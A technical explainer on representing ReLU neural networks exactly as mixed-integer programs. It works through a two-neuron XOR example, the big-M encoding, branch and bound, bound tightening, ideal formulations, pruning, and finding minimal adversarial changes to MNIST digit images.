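# Interpreting ReLU networks exactly with mixed-integer programming

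## ReLU networks, decision boundaries and exact answers

A neural network is a function that turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or the entries on a loan application, into one or more output numbers. Training sets the constants in the function, often millions of them, and the resulting formula is far too long for anyone to read. However, one large family of networks, those built from a simple operation named ReLU, can be written exactly as a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. Mixed-integer programming, a branch of optimisation, deals with problems of this kind, and its software can return an answer together with a proof that the answer is right. For a network of modest size, the software can find with certainty the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, or which entries on a loan application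 settle the decision whatever the others are.

### Neurons, layers and scores

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each input by a constant, called a weight, then adds up the products and one more constant, called the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives an example of a neuron with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, its pre-activation is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.87.

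The neuron then applies a fixed function to its pre-activation and passes on the result. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A ReLU neuron with a pre-activation of 0.87 outputs 0.87. If its bias were −0.5, the pre-activation would be −0.13 and the output 0. A neuron is "on" when its pre-activation is positive and "off" otherwise. ReLU is the most common such function in current networks, according to *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the links between neural networks and linear optimisation. Many transformer language models instead use smooth functions similar to ReLU, which can be rewritten as linear constraints only approximately.

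Neurons that read the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The layers before the last are called hidden layers. In a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes, the last layer usually leaves out the ReLU and outputs a weighted sum, the class score. With two classes, one score is enough. The network predicts the positive class when the score is at least 0 and the negative class otherwise. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses the same cut-off. Training normally converts the score to a probability, but this doesn't change the prediction, because the probability is at least one half exactly when the score is at least 0. With more than two classes, each class has its own score, and the network predicts the class with the highest one.

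The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. For a single neuron with two inputs, this boundary is a straight line, so the neuron can only separate classes that lie on opposite sides of a line.

### The example network

The running example has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons. Its score is

f = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − 0.5,

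and it predicts the positive class when f ≥ 0. The hidden weights come from a textbook network that Jurafsky and Martin take over from Goodfellow and colleagues. Their version outputs 1 or 0 at the corners of the square; subtracting 0.5 makes the sign of the score carry the decision.

| x1 | x2 | First neuron's output | Second neuron's output | f | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | negative |
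| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | positive |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | positive |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | negative |

At the corners, then, the network computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. No single neuron can do this. Suppose one could, with score w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b. The two negative corners require b < 0 and w1 + w2 + b < 0, which add up to w1 + w2 + 2b < 0. The two positive corners require w1 + b ≥ 0 and w2 + b ≥ 0, which add up to w1 + w2 + 2b ≥ 0, a contradiction.

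Between the corners, f depends only on the sum x1 + x2. It rises from −0.5 at the bottom-left corner to its peak of 0.5 on the diagonal x1 + x2 = 1, then falls back to −0.5 at the top-right corner. It crosses zero twice, so the decision boundary consists of two parallel lines. The line x1 + x2 = 0.5 cuts off the bottom-left corner, running from (0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5), and the line x1 + x2 = 1.5 cuts off the top-right corner, running from (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 1). The positive class is the band between the lines, including the lines themselves, and fills three quarters of the square.

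### One linear formula for each activation pattern

The second neuron switches on at the diagonal x1 + x2 = 1, and the slope of f changes there. A ReLU network bends only where a neuron switches on or off. The diagonal is not part of the decision boundary, because the class is positive on both sides of it.

To see why, write down for a given input which neurons are on and which are off. This list is the activation pattern. Take a network with one hidden layer and put its hidden weights in a matrix W, its hidden biases in a vector b, its output weights in a vector v and its output bias in a number c, so that f(x) = v·ReLU(Wx + b) + c. Now pick a pattern, and let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. For each input with that pattern, ReLU(Wx + b) is the same as D(Wx + b), and so

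f(x) = (vDW)x + (vDb + c).

Neither bracket depends on x, so the whole expression is a single linear formula with a constant. In a deeper network, the same step applies at each layer, because feeding one linear formula into another gives a linear formula.

A linear piece is a set of inputs that share one activation pattern. Its edges are straight because each neuron contributes one linear inequality, which requires its pre-activation to be either positive or non-positive. In two dimensions, a piece is therefore a polygon. Where two pieces meet, some neuron's pre-activation is exactly 0. Huchette and colleagues point out that the two pieces' formulas agree there because the network's output is continuous, so the score on an edge is the same whichever piece the edge is assigned to.

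The example network has two pieces of any size in its square:

- where x1 + x2 ≤ 1, the first neuron is on and the second off, and f = x1 + x2 − 0.5;
- where x1 + x2 > 1, both are on, and f = 1.5 − x1 − x2.

At the point (0, 0), the first neuron's pre-activation is 0, so the neuron counts as off, but the first formula still holds. No input, inside or outside the square, turns the first neuron off and the second on, because x1 + x2 would have to be both at most 0 and more than 1.

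The usual term for a piece is "linear region", but *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) finds that several non-equivalent definitions are in use, which has caused some confusion and a few minor errors. For example, if two neighbouring patterns yield the same formula, they may be counted as either one region or two. Here a piece always means one pattern, so they count as two pieces.

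You can go through the pieces of a two-neuron network by hand, but n neurons have up to 2ⁿ patterns, and listing them all becomes impractical as n grows. Instead, a 0-or-1 variable can represent the state of each neuron, so that a single optimisation problem covers every pattern.

### Optimisation, solvers and proof

An optimisation problem consists of decision variables, an objective to maximise or minimise, and constraints that a solution must meet. In a linear program, the objective and constraints are linear, and the variables may take fractional values. Finding the highest score on the lower piece of the example network is a linear program: maximise x1 + x2 − 0.5, subject to x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and both inputs being between 0 and 1. The answer is 0.5, because x1 + x2 can be at most 1 on that piece.

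A mixed-integer program (MIP) is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here those variables are binary, meaning they can only be 0 or 1. A solver is a general-purpose program that searches for the best solution to such a problem. Unlike a search by trial and error, it also proves a limit on how good any solution can be.

A small packing problem shows how. A bag holds 4 kilograms. Three items weigh 2, 3 and 1 kilograms and are worth 5, 4 and 3. Each item goes in whole or stays out, so there are three binary variables. Packing the first and third items gives a value of 8. To check whether another packing is better, the solver lets each variable take any value between 0 and 1. This gives an ordinary linear program, called the linear relaxation. Its optimum packs the first and third items and a third of the second, for a value of about 9.33. No real packing can beat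 that, but one worth 9 might still exist, so the solver splits the problem on the second item. With that item left out, the relaxation gives 8. With it packed, only 1 kilogram of capacity remains and the relaxation gives 7. Neither branch can beat 8, which proves that packing the first and third items is optimal.

Finding the solution took one guess here, and the rest of the work went into proving it optimal. In practice, too, the proof often takes most of the work. If time runs out before the best solution found matches the bound, the solver reports the gap between them. No undiscovered solution can be better by more than this gap. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, cite solver speed-ups of three to six orders of magnitude since the early 2000s, from better algorithms and hardware combined.

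Better engineering probably cannot remove some limits. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly. Every known method that solves all cases of such a problem has a worst-case running time that grows extremely fast with the problem's size. Most researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-hard problems are harder still. They have the form "is there a choice such that for all inputs...", so even checking a proposed choice can be hard.

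Questions about ReLU networks fall into both groups. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any permitted input leads to a specified kind of output, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. An earlier version of that work, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), attributes the difficulty to the number of ReLU neurons. This fits the count of patterns above, since each pattern on its own is only a linear program. For inputs that are all 0 or 1, Barceló and colleagues showed that finding the fewest inputs to flip to change the class is NP-hard, while finding the fewest inputs whose values guarantee the class is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that the second result also holds for continuous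 inputs. These are all worst-case results. A particular network may be much easier, and usually the only way to find out is to run the solver.

### Exact answers and the other kinds

Most methods for explaining networks avoid this computation by running the network on a sample of inputs or by following its gradient, the rate at which the score changes with small changes in each input. Both approaches can mislead, even on the example network.

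When both inputs lie between 0 and 0.26, the prediction is negative almost everywhere but positive at (0.26, 0.26), where the score is 0.02. The inputs with positive scores form a triangle that covers only about 0.3% of this square, so 100 inputs drawn at random would all miss it roughly three times in four. A solver that maximizes the score over the square returns 0.02 and the input that produces it. If the maximum had been below 0, the solver would have proved that every prediction in the square is negative, which no number of random samples can prove.

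The gradient goes wrong in a different way, because it describes only the piece where it is computed. On the lower piece, the score rises by 1 for each unit of either input. Extending that slope from (0, 0) to (1, 1) predicts a score of 1.5, but the actual score there is −0.5.

Researchers throughout the field judge explanations by their fidelity and size. Fidelity is how closely an explanation, or a simpler model fitted to imitate the network, agrees with the network, usually averaged over sampled inputs. Size is the number of features, rules or terms that a reader must take in. Vidal and Ferry describe this kind of simplicity as a widely used stand-in for transparency. The rule "always negative" on the small square is false, but it would do very well on both measures because it agrees with the network on 99.7% of the inputs and is as short as a rule can be.

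An exact answer always belongs to a stated set of inputs, and it can change completely with the set. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a small network with untidy weights,

g(a, b) = 0.24·ReLU(0.33a + 0.2b) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1a + 1.13b) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03a − 1.03b) + 0.07.

The network outputs 3.049 at (3, 2), 9.026 at (4, 9) and 92.79 at (4, 93), so it seems to return roughly the larger of its two inputs. Checking each linear piece confirms this for inputs between 0 and 1 and gives exact limits on the error. The output is always too high, by at least 0.0624 and at most 0.1483. These limits are guaranteed only for inputs in that range. At (−10, −10), for example, all three hidden neurons are off and the network outputs 0.07 instead of roughly −10.

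An exact answer concerns only the network itself. A solver can prove that no change of a given size to a photograph alters the label "dog", but not that the photograph shows a dog. That would require a mathematical definition of which pixel values depict dogs, and as Bollig remarks, anyone who had such a definition would probably not need the network. A solver can check properties that refer only to inputs and outputs, such as whether a loan decision can change when only the applicant's gender changes. If the network learned from bad data, a proof still describes its behavior accurately, but does not show that its outputs are correct.

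## Turning a small network into linear constraints

A solver works with linear equations and inequalities, and the ReLU function y = max(0, t) is neither. The standard way around this gives each neuron a binary variable z, equal to 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. It also needs two numbers in advance: a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the neuron's pre-activation t, valid for every input in question. When l is negative and u is positive, the constraints are

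- y ≥ t
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ t − l(1 − z)
- y ≤ u·z

These constraints make y equal ReLU(t) for either value of z. With z = 1, the constraint y ≤ t − l(1 − z) becomes y ≤ t. Together with y ≥ t, it gives y = t, and y ≥ 0 then permits only inputs with t ≥ 0. The remaining constraint, y ≤ u, excludes nothing. With z = 0, the constraint y ≤ u·z becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ t permits only inputs with t ≤ 0. The remaining constraint becomes 0 ≤ t − l, which holds because l is a lower bound on t.

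Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, proved this equivalence and used the encoding to test image classifiers. The encoding is usually called the big-M formulation, because M traditionally denotes a constant large enough to stop a constraint from having any effect. Here that constant is −l when the neuron is off and u when it is on.

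Fischetti and Jo (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks and Mixed Integer Linear Optimization*, instead split the pre-activation t into a positive part y and a negative part h, so that t = y − h with both parts at least 0, and use the binary variable to force one of them to 0. Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, write the split with explicit bounds, y ≤ u·z and h ≤ −l(1 − z). Substituting h = y − t gives the four inequalities above, so the choice between the two forms is mostly a matter of convenience. A small advantage of the split form is that h measures how far a neuron is from switching on.

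The encoding of a whole network consists of one linear equation for each pre-activation, in terms of the previous layer's outputs, and the four inequalities for each neuron. The unknowns are the inputs, the neurons' outputs and the binary variables.

Other operations made of linear parts can be encoded in a similar way. For example, many image networks take the maximum of several numbers. Tjeng and colleagues encode this by giving each number a binary variable and requiring exactly one of these variables to equal 1. They leave out any number whose upper bound is below another's lower bound, because it can never be the maximum. The same encoding works for finding the highest class score.

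### The example network near the middle of the square

In the example network, the first neuron's pre-activation is x1 + x2, which lies between 0 and 2. It is never negative, so the neuron is stable: its output always equals x1 + x2, and it needs no binary variable. (A neuron with u ≤ 0 is stable too, and its output is always 0.) The second neuron's pre-activation, x1 + x2 − 1, lies between −1 and 1, so this neuron does need one. With l = −1 and u = 1, the entire network becomes

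f = x1 + x2 − 2y − 0.5, where y ≥ x1 + x2 − 1, y ≥ 0, y ≤ x1 + x2 − z, y ≤ z, and z is 0 or 1.

At the centre of the square, (0.5, 0.5), the score is 0.5 and the class is positive. To check whether the class can change when each input moves by at most 0.2, we restrict both inputs to between 0.3 and 0.7 and minimise f. A minimum of at least 0 proves that the class stays positive.

The linear relaxation lets z be fractional. The score falls as y rises, so minimizing the score makes y as large as possible. The limits y ≤ x1 + x2 − z and y ≤ z allow the largest y when z = (x1 + x2)/2, which gives y = (x1 + x2)/2. Substituting this into the score gives f = −0.5 for all inputs. That is the lowest score anywhere in the full square, so restricting the inputs to the smaller square does not tighten the relaxation's bound.

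The bounds are too loose for the smaller square. There, x1 + x2 stays between 0.6 and 1.4, so the second neuron's pre-activation stays between −0.4 and 0.4. With l = −0.4 and u = 0.4, the two upper limits become y ≤ x1 + x2 − 0.6 − 0.4z and y ≤ 0.4z. Adding them gives y ≤ (x1 + x2 − 0.6)/2, which raises the lowest relaxed score to 0.1. Because this score is positive, solving a single linear program is enough to prove that the class cannot change.

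More generally, eliminating z from the relaxed constraints leaves

y ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l),

a straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). The relaxation accepts every output in the triangle between this line and the graph of ReLU. The triangle is tallest at t = 0, where its height is −lu/(u − l). That is 0.5 for bounds of −1 and 1, and 0.2 for bounds of −0.4 and 0.4. If the bounds on the second neuron are −M and M, the relaxation of this example returns 0.5 − M.

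The formula also shows why the encoding should keep −l and u as separate constants. According to Tjeng and colleagues, several earlier verifiers used the larger of the two in both places. For a neuron with l = −0.1 and u = 2, using 2 for both raises the triangle's height from about 0.095 to 1.

### Branch and bound

Suppose the solver is given only the loose bounds, −1 and 1. Its relaxation returns −0.5, perhaps at the input (0.3, 0.3) with z = 0.3 and y = 0.3. The network can't produce this solution, since the second neuron's true output at that input is 0. But the input is valid, and running the network on it gives a score of 0.1. The true minimum is therefore between −0.5 and 0.1.

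It closes this gap by splitting the problem on z, as in the packing example earlier.

- With z = 0, the neuron is off, so y = 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1. The score is x1 + x2 − 0.5, and its minimum is 0.1, at (0.3, 0.3).
- With z = 1, the neuron is on, so y = x1 + x2 − 1 and x1 + x2 ≥ 1. The score is 1.5 − x1 − x2, and its minimum is 0.1, at (0.7, 0.7).

Neither branch contains a score below 0.1, so 0.1 is the exact answer. The proof consists of three linear programs, one before the split and one for each branch.

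This procedure is called branch and bound. At worst, repeated splitting ends with one branch for each activation pattern, which is no better than listing them all. The solver saves work by abandoning branches early. It drops a branch when the relaxation has no solution, because then no permitted input has that combination of neurons on and off. It also drops a branch when the relaxed score there is no better than the best score found so far for an actual input. If the relaxation returns only zeros and ones for the on/off variables, its solution corresponds to an actual input and the branch needs no further splitting.

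For a yes-or-no question, the solver can stop even earlier. It has proved that the class is constant near (0.5, 0.5) once every open branch has a lower bound above 0, even if the exact minimum is still unknown. With the tightened bounds, this happens before any split.

Commercial solvers add other techniques to this core. *Pruning for Efficient Deterministic Global Optimization over Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into three stages. Preprocessing shrinks the problem and tightens its bounds. During the search, the solver adds cutting planes, which are inequalities that remove fractional solutions without removing any integer solutions. It also uses heuristics such as rounding to look for good integer solutions, which allow it to drop more branches.

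Good bounds also matter on real networks. Tjeng and colleagues took a classifier of handwritten digits, trained to resist small changes, and let every pixel change by up to 0.1. When they computed the neurons' bounds over only these small changes, the solver explored an average of 1.91 search-tree nodes per image, with a median of 0, and the total time was 3.5 seconds per image. When they computed the bounds over all valid images, the average rose to about 650 nodes and the time to 58 seconds, not counting an initial hour spent on bounds that all the images could share. Bounds over all valid images are looser than necessary, like using −1 and 1 in place of −0.4 and 0.4 in the toy network.

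### Where the bounds come from

Interval arithmetic is the usual way to bound pre-activations with little compute. To find the lowest possible pre-activation, it multiplies each positive weight by the smallest value of its input and each negative weight by the largest, then sums the products and adds the bias. To find the highest, it swaps the smallest and largest values. ReLU turns any negative bound into 0, and the results are the input ranges for the next layer.

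Interval arithmetic is exact in the first layer, as long as each input has its own independent range. It is not exact in deeper layers, because the inputs to a neuron there depend on one another. The score of the example network shows this. Within the smaller square, the first neuron outputs between 0.6 and 1.4 and the second between 0 and 0.4. Interval arithmetic combines the first neuron's minimum with the second's maximum and puts the lowest score at 0.6 − 2·0.4 − 0.5 = −0.7. But these two values never occur together, because the first neuron outputs 0.6 only at (0.3, 0.3), where the second outputs 0. With a lower bound of −0.7, interval arithmetic alone cannot prove that the class is constant, although it did supply the bounds used in the relaxation to prove it.

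Linear programs account for such dependencies. For each neuron, one program minimises the pre-activation and another maximises it, subject to the relaxed constraints of all earlier layers. The deepest network that Lastruccio and colleagues tested has 20 layers of 102 neurons, so it would require solving 4,080 linear programs before starting on the main problem.

The most accurate method keeps the binary variables of the earlier layers, so computing each bound requires solving a small MIP. The bounds are as tight as possible if the solver finishes, but computing them is NP-hard.

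Badilla and colleagues compared the last two methods with a bound much cruder than interval arithmetic. It computes a single number for a whole layer, by multiplying the largest total of absolute weights in any neuron by the largest input bound and adding the largest bias. All four methods can be worked out by hand for the example network, with both inputs between 0.3 and 0.7:

| Method | Second neuron's pre-activation | Score |
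|---|---|---|
| One number per layer | −2.4 to 2.4 | −7.7 to 7.7 |
| Interval arithmetic | −0.4 to 0.4 | −0.7 to 0.9 |
| Linear programs | −0.4 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Small MIPs | −0.4 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

The crude bound also assigns −2.4 to 2.4 to the first neuron, which would then get a binary variable that it doesn't need.

Badilla and colleagues found that linear programs usually offer the best trade-off between tight bounds and solving time on real networks. They trained 96 digit classifiers with different depths, widths and training penalties, and gave the solver up to an hour for each bound. The linear programs took much less time than the MIPs and gave very similar bounds. The largest relative difference was in a network with 10 layers of 100 neurons, where the linear program's bound was twice as large as the MIP's. The relative difference grew exponentially from layer to layer.

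They then used the bounds to search for small changes to an image that would alter its class. They solved the most problems to proven optimality with the MIP bounds. But the bounds from linear programs did better overall if a remaining gap of 1% was acceptable, even though the comparison left out the extra time needed to compute the MIP bounds. Even the crude bounds worked about as well as the others on shallow networks, while the MIP bounds were best on the deepest ones. Badilla and colleagues suggest using crude bounds for the first layers, linear programs for the middle layers and MIPs for the last ones. This seems sensible, but they did not test it.

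Tjeng and colleagues reduce computation in another way, by running interval arithmetic first and using linear programs only for neurons whose state is still undetermined. If a neuron's lower bound is at least 0 or its upper bound is at most 0, the neuron is stable and its encoding is already exact, so tightening its bounds further would not help. This approach cut the average time for computing bounds from 7.7 to 3.4 seconds per image.

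### When a neuron has several inputs

Even with tight bounds, the encoding has weaknesses. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) proved in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* that the four inequalities are the best possible for a ReLU whose input is a single number t between l and u. They call this encoding "ideal", meaning that z is 0 or 1 at every corner of the relaxed region. A linear program always has an optimal solution at a corner, so the relaxation gives the exact answer for one such neuron on its own.

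This is why the tightened relaxation gives the exact answer, 0.1, in the example. Only one neuron is unstable, and the score depends on the inputs only through their sum, so the problem effectively has a single input.

A neuron usually has several inputs, and the encoding is then no longer ideal, because it uses only their weighted sum t and not the individual inputs. Anderson and colleagues show this with a neuron that differs from the example's second neuron only in its bias, and the same argument applies here. At the corner (1, 0), the second neuron's pre-activation and output are both 0. With bounds of −1 and 1, the relaxation also allows an output of 0.5, with z = 0.5. But the neuron's true output y never exceeds x2, because x1 + x2 − 1 is at most x2 when x1 is at most 1, and x2 is never negative. Adding the inequality y ≤ x2 therefore rules out the false output at (1, 0) without excluding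 any true output.

Adding it can change an answer. Suppose both inputs can be anywhere in the full square, provided that x1 exceeds x2 by at least 0.6. With bounds of −1 and 1, the standard relaxation still puts the lowest score at −0.5. With y ≤ x2 added, the score is at least x1 + x2 − 2·x2 − 0.5 = x1 − x2 − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. This is the true minimum, which the network reaches at (0.6, 0). (In this small case, recomputing the bounds under the new condition would have worked too.)

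The error can grow without limit as the number of inputs increases. Anderson and colleagues consider a neuron that adds up its inputs, each of which can range from −1 to 1. If there are ten inputs and they alternate between 1 and −1, the neuron's output is 0, but the standard relaxation accepts any output up to 5.

To repair the encoding completely, Anderson and colleagues add one inequality for every subset of the neuron's inputs. Suppose the weights wᵢ are positive, the bias is b, and each input xᵢ lies between Lᵢ and Uᵢ. For a subset I, the inequality is

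y ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − z)) + (b + Σ wᵢUᵢ)z,

where the first sum runs over the inputs in I and the second over the rest. With z = 1, it leaves the inputs in I as they are and replaces the others by their largest values, so the right-hand side is at least t. With z = 0, the right-hand side is a sum of non-negative terms. For the example's second neuron there are four subsets:

- no inputs: y ≤ z
- x1 only: y ≤ x1
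- x2 only: y ≤ x2
- both inputs: y ≤ x1 + x2 − z

The first and last are the upper bounds from the standard encoding, and the other two are new. With all four, the encoding of a single neuron is ideal again, for any number of inputs.

A neuron with n inputs has 2ⁿ such inequalities, too many to write down when the inputs are hundreds of pixels. But most of them never matter, and the solver can add the others as needed. It solves the relaxation with the standard encoding, finds the inequality that the solution violates most, adds it and solves again.

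Finding that inequality takes only one pass through the inputs. The procedure compares each input's current value with the point a fraction z of the way from Lᵢ to Uᵢ, and puts the input in I if its value is lower. In the false solution at (1, 0) with z = 0.5, that point is 0.5 for both inputs. Only x2 is below it, so the procedure picks y ≤ x2, which the solution violates by 0.5.

Anderson and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier with 692 ReLU neurons, letting each pixel change by up to 0.1. They gave Gurobi, a commercial solver, up to 30 minutes for each of 100 problems. With the standard encoding, it failed to finish 79 of them and took 1,233 seconds on average. Adding the new inequalities on demand cut the average to 174 seconds. For a second network, trained with a penalty on large weights, the average fell from 435 seconds to 9, and the new method solved every problem in under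 two minutes.

An older ideal encoding for each neuron adds variables instead of inequalities, giving every neuron its own copy of all its inputs. In a network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, this raises the number of continuous variables from 984 to 89,384. In the experiment, this encoding was faster than the standard one on the first network, at 890 seconds, but much slower on the second, at 1,120 seconds.

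In *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021) develop encodings between the standard and ideal ones. They divide a neuron's inputs into groups and add one variable per group to represent its share of the weighted sum. A single group is equivalent to the standard encoding, and one group per input gives the ideal one. Merging two groups always loses some tightness. The example's second neuron has only two inputs, so there is no intermediate option, but for a neuron with hundreds of inputs, a few groups can often give most of the benefit.

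Tsay and colleagues also recommend grouping inputs whose weights are similar in size. If the weights are 1, 1, 100 and 100, pairing a small weight with a large one leaves the input with the small weight almost unconstrained. Their formulations solved 25% more problems within an hour than the standard encoding, and were 2.2 times as fast on average on the problems that were solved.

All these guarantees apply to one neuron at a time. Combining ideal encodings of single neurons does not give an ideal encoding of the network, so the solver still has to branch.

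### Changing the network to suit the solver

Two papers from 2026 change the network to make it easier to encode, whereas the methods so far take it as given. Both papers study networks trained to imitate a known function or an engineering model. A solver then optimises over the trained network.

Lastruccio and colleagues use pruning, which removes weights or whole neurons that seem to contribute little. They repeatedly removed the smallest weights, or the neurons with the smallest weights, and retrained what was left. Pruning made the optimisation ten to ten thousand times as fast across more than 1,000 networks, with the largest gains on the largest networks. The results were similar with Gurobi and HiGHS, a free solver.

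Part of the gain comes from having fewer variables, and part from tighter bounds. Under interval arithmetic, the gap between a neuron's bounds is the sum, over its inputs, of the weight's absolute value times the width of the input's range. Setting a weight to 0 removes a term from this sum, and ReLU never widens a range, so pruning cannot widen these gaps. Retraining could widen them because it changes the remaining weights, but they still shrank in the experiments. The effect builds up from layer to layer. In the deepest large networks, the average gap was around 10¹⁰ before pruning. A method that also penalises unneeded neurons during training reduced it by up to ten orders of magnitude while removing 60% of the neurons.

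Pruning reduces accuracy, but by widely varying amounts. Removing 99% of the weights from a small, deep network raised its average error by up to 70 percentage points. But in a model of a chemical plant, large networks that had reached the two-hour limit could be solved within seconds after pruning, with errors mostly below 1%.

Even a small amount of pruning produces a different network. In the example, removing the weight from x2 to the second neuron changes that neuron's pre-activation to x1 − 1, which is never positive. The neuron is therefore always off and needs no binary variable, and the score becomes x1 + x2 − 0.5, which is linear. Its lowest value within 0.2 of (0.5, 0.5) is still 0.1, so the two networks give the same answer to the question in that neighbourhood. At (1, 1), however, the new score is 1.5, which changes the class from negative to positive. The pruned network no longer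 computes XOR, so a property proved for it may not hold for the original.

Lastruccio and colleagues describe work by Pham and colleagues (2025) that solves the problem on a pruned copy of the network and then transfers the solution to the original. Individual solutions transfer more easily than proofs because running the original network on an input that changes the copy's class shows whether the original's class changes too, while there is no comparable check for a proof that the copy has no such input.

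In *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, Tsay (2026) adds a penalty to the usual training error for properties that make the network hard to solve. One penalty is the average distance between a neuron's lower and upper bounds. Another measures how far each unstable neuron is from being stable. A third is the difference between the network's true output at a training input and the output found by solving the relaxation there.

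The table gives results for networks with five hidden layers of 25 neurons, trained with the weakest penalty tested. The first three columns of results are for networks trained on one test function, and the last two are averages over three functions, relative to training without a penalty.

| Penalty | Unstable neurons | Relaxation gap | Solving time | Squared error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
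| None | 125 | 350.81 | over 1,800 s | 1 | 1 |
| Large weights | 105 | 0.28 | 2.0 s | 32.9 | 1.7 |
| Distance between bounds | 79 | 0.24 | 1.7 s | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Distance from stability | 88 | 0.54 | 8.1 s | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Relaxation error | 125 | 0.01 | 582 s | 0.9 | 10.9 |
| Bounds and relaxation error | 77 | 0.00 | 0.6 s | 0.9 | 10.3 |

The penalty on relaxation error almost eliminates the gap, but every neuron stays unstable, and the solver still takes nearly ten minutes because it has so many binary variables to branch on. The combined penalty reduces both the gap and the number of unstable neurons. At this strength, the network's error is slightly lower than without the penalty. A penalty a hundred times as strong lets the solver finish in 0.01 seconds but multiplies the network's error by about 43.

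Training with such a penalty avoids the problem with pruned copies if people then use the trained network, because the solver analyses that same network. It does not help someone who has to explain a network already in use, since they cannot change its weights and can only improve the bounds and the encoding.

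## Handwritten digits: the distance to the decision boundary

At the centre of the example square, the class stays positive when each input moves by at most 0.2. The solver can use the same encoding to find the smallest change that alters the class. Given an input x, it minimises the distance from x to a second input x′, subject to the constraints that encode the network at x′ and one more that requires x′ to have a different class. When x is an image and the change is too small to matter to a person, researchers call x′ an adversarial example.

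### Writing distances with linear constraints

Distances involve absolute values, which are not linear, but minimising a distance takes no extra binary variables. Tjeng and colleagues list the forms for three common distances. For the largest change in any coordinate, the program gets one new variable ε and two constraints for each coordinate j:

ε ≥ x′ⱼ − xⱼ and ε ≥ xⱼ − x′ⱼ.

It then minimises ε. The constraints keep ε at least as large as every change, so its minimum equals the largest change. For the sum of all changes, each coordinate gets its own variable δⱼ with the same two constraints, and the objective is the sum of the δⱼ. Straight-line distance makes the objective quadratic, so the solver must accept quadratic objectives.

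The example network predicts the positive class when f ≥ 0, so leaving that class requires f < 0. Solvers do not accept strict inequalities, and with one the problem would have no best solution, because any move that lowers both inputs from 0.5 by more than 0.25 could be made slightly smaller and still change the class. The usual remedy is to require f ≤ −m for a small margin m. On the lower piece, this means x1 + x2 ≤ 0.5 − m, so each input has to fall by 0.25 + m/2. With m = 0.001, the solver returns 0.2505. As m shrinks, the answer approaches 0.25, the distance to the boundary. Raising both inputs by the same amount works equally well, so the solver may return either solution.

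The summed distance from (0.5, 0.5) to the boundary is 0.5. The points (0.25, 0.25) and (0, 0.5) both lie at this distance, though the second changes only x1. On images, the choice of distance strongly affects what the solution looks like. Under the largest-coordinate distance, once one pixel has changed by ε, changing every other pixel by ε doesn't increase the distance, so solutions tend to alter the whole image slightly. Under the summed distance, every change adds to the total, so the solver concentrates the changes in the few pixels with the most effect.

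### Two or three pixels

In *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs* (2017), an early version of their 2018 paper, Fischetti and Jo solved this problem for networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Their smallest network had three hidden layers of eight neurons and classified 93% of the test images correctly.

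They chose the wrong digit in advance by adding 5 to the true digit and keeping only the last digit of the sum, so a 0 had to become a 5 and a 6 had to become a 1. They minimised the summed distance while requiring the wrong digit's score to be at least 20% higher than every other score. Changing two or three pixels was often enough. When they allowed no pixel to change by more than 0.2, the solver had to change more pixels.

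These changes are larger than the distance to the nearest boundary because they lead to one particular digit and go well past the point where the class changes. A relative margin also needs positive scores, because if every score were 0, the condition would hold without any digit being ahead. The method can express such requirements with only a few extra linear constraints.

Fischetti and Jo then timed the search on five networks, with 100 runs for each and a limit of 300 seconds per run. They used CPLEX, a commercial solver, on an ordinary notebook computer. The table compares the solver's own bounds on the neurons with tighter bounds that they computed beforehand by solving a small MIP for each one. The times exclude this preparation, which each network needs only once.

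| Hidden layers | Neurons | Solved, solver's bounds | Average time | Solved, tighter bounds | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 100% | 1.0 s | 100% | 0.6 s |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 48 | 97% | 48.2 s | 100% | 7.5 s |
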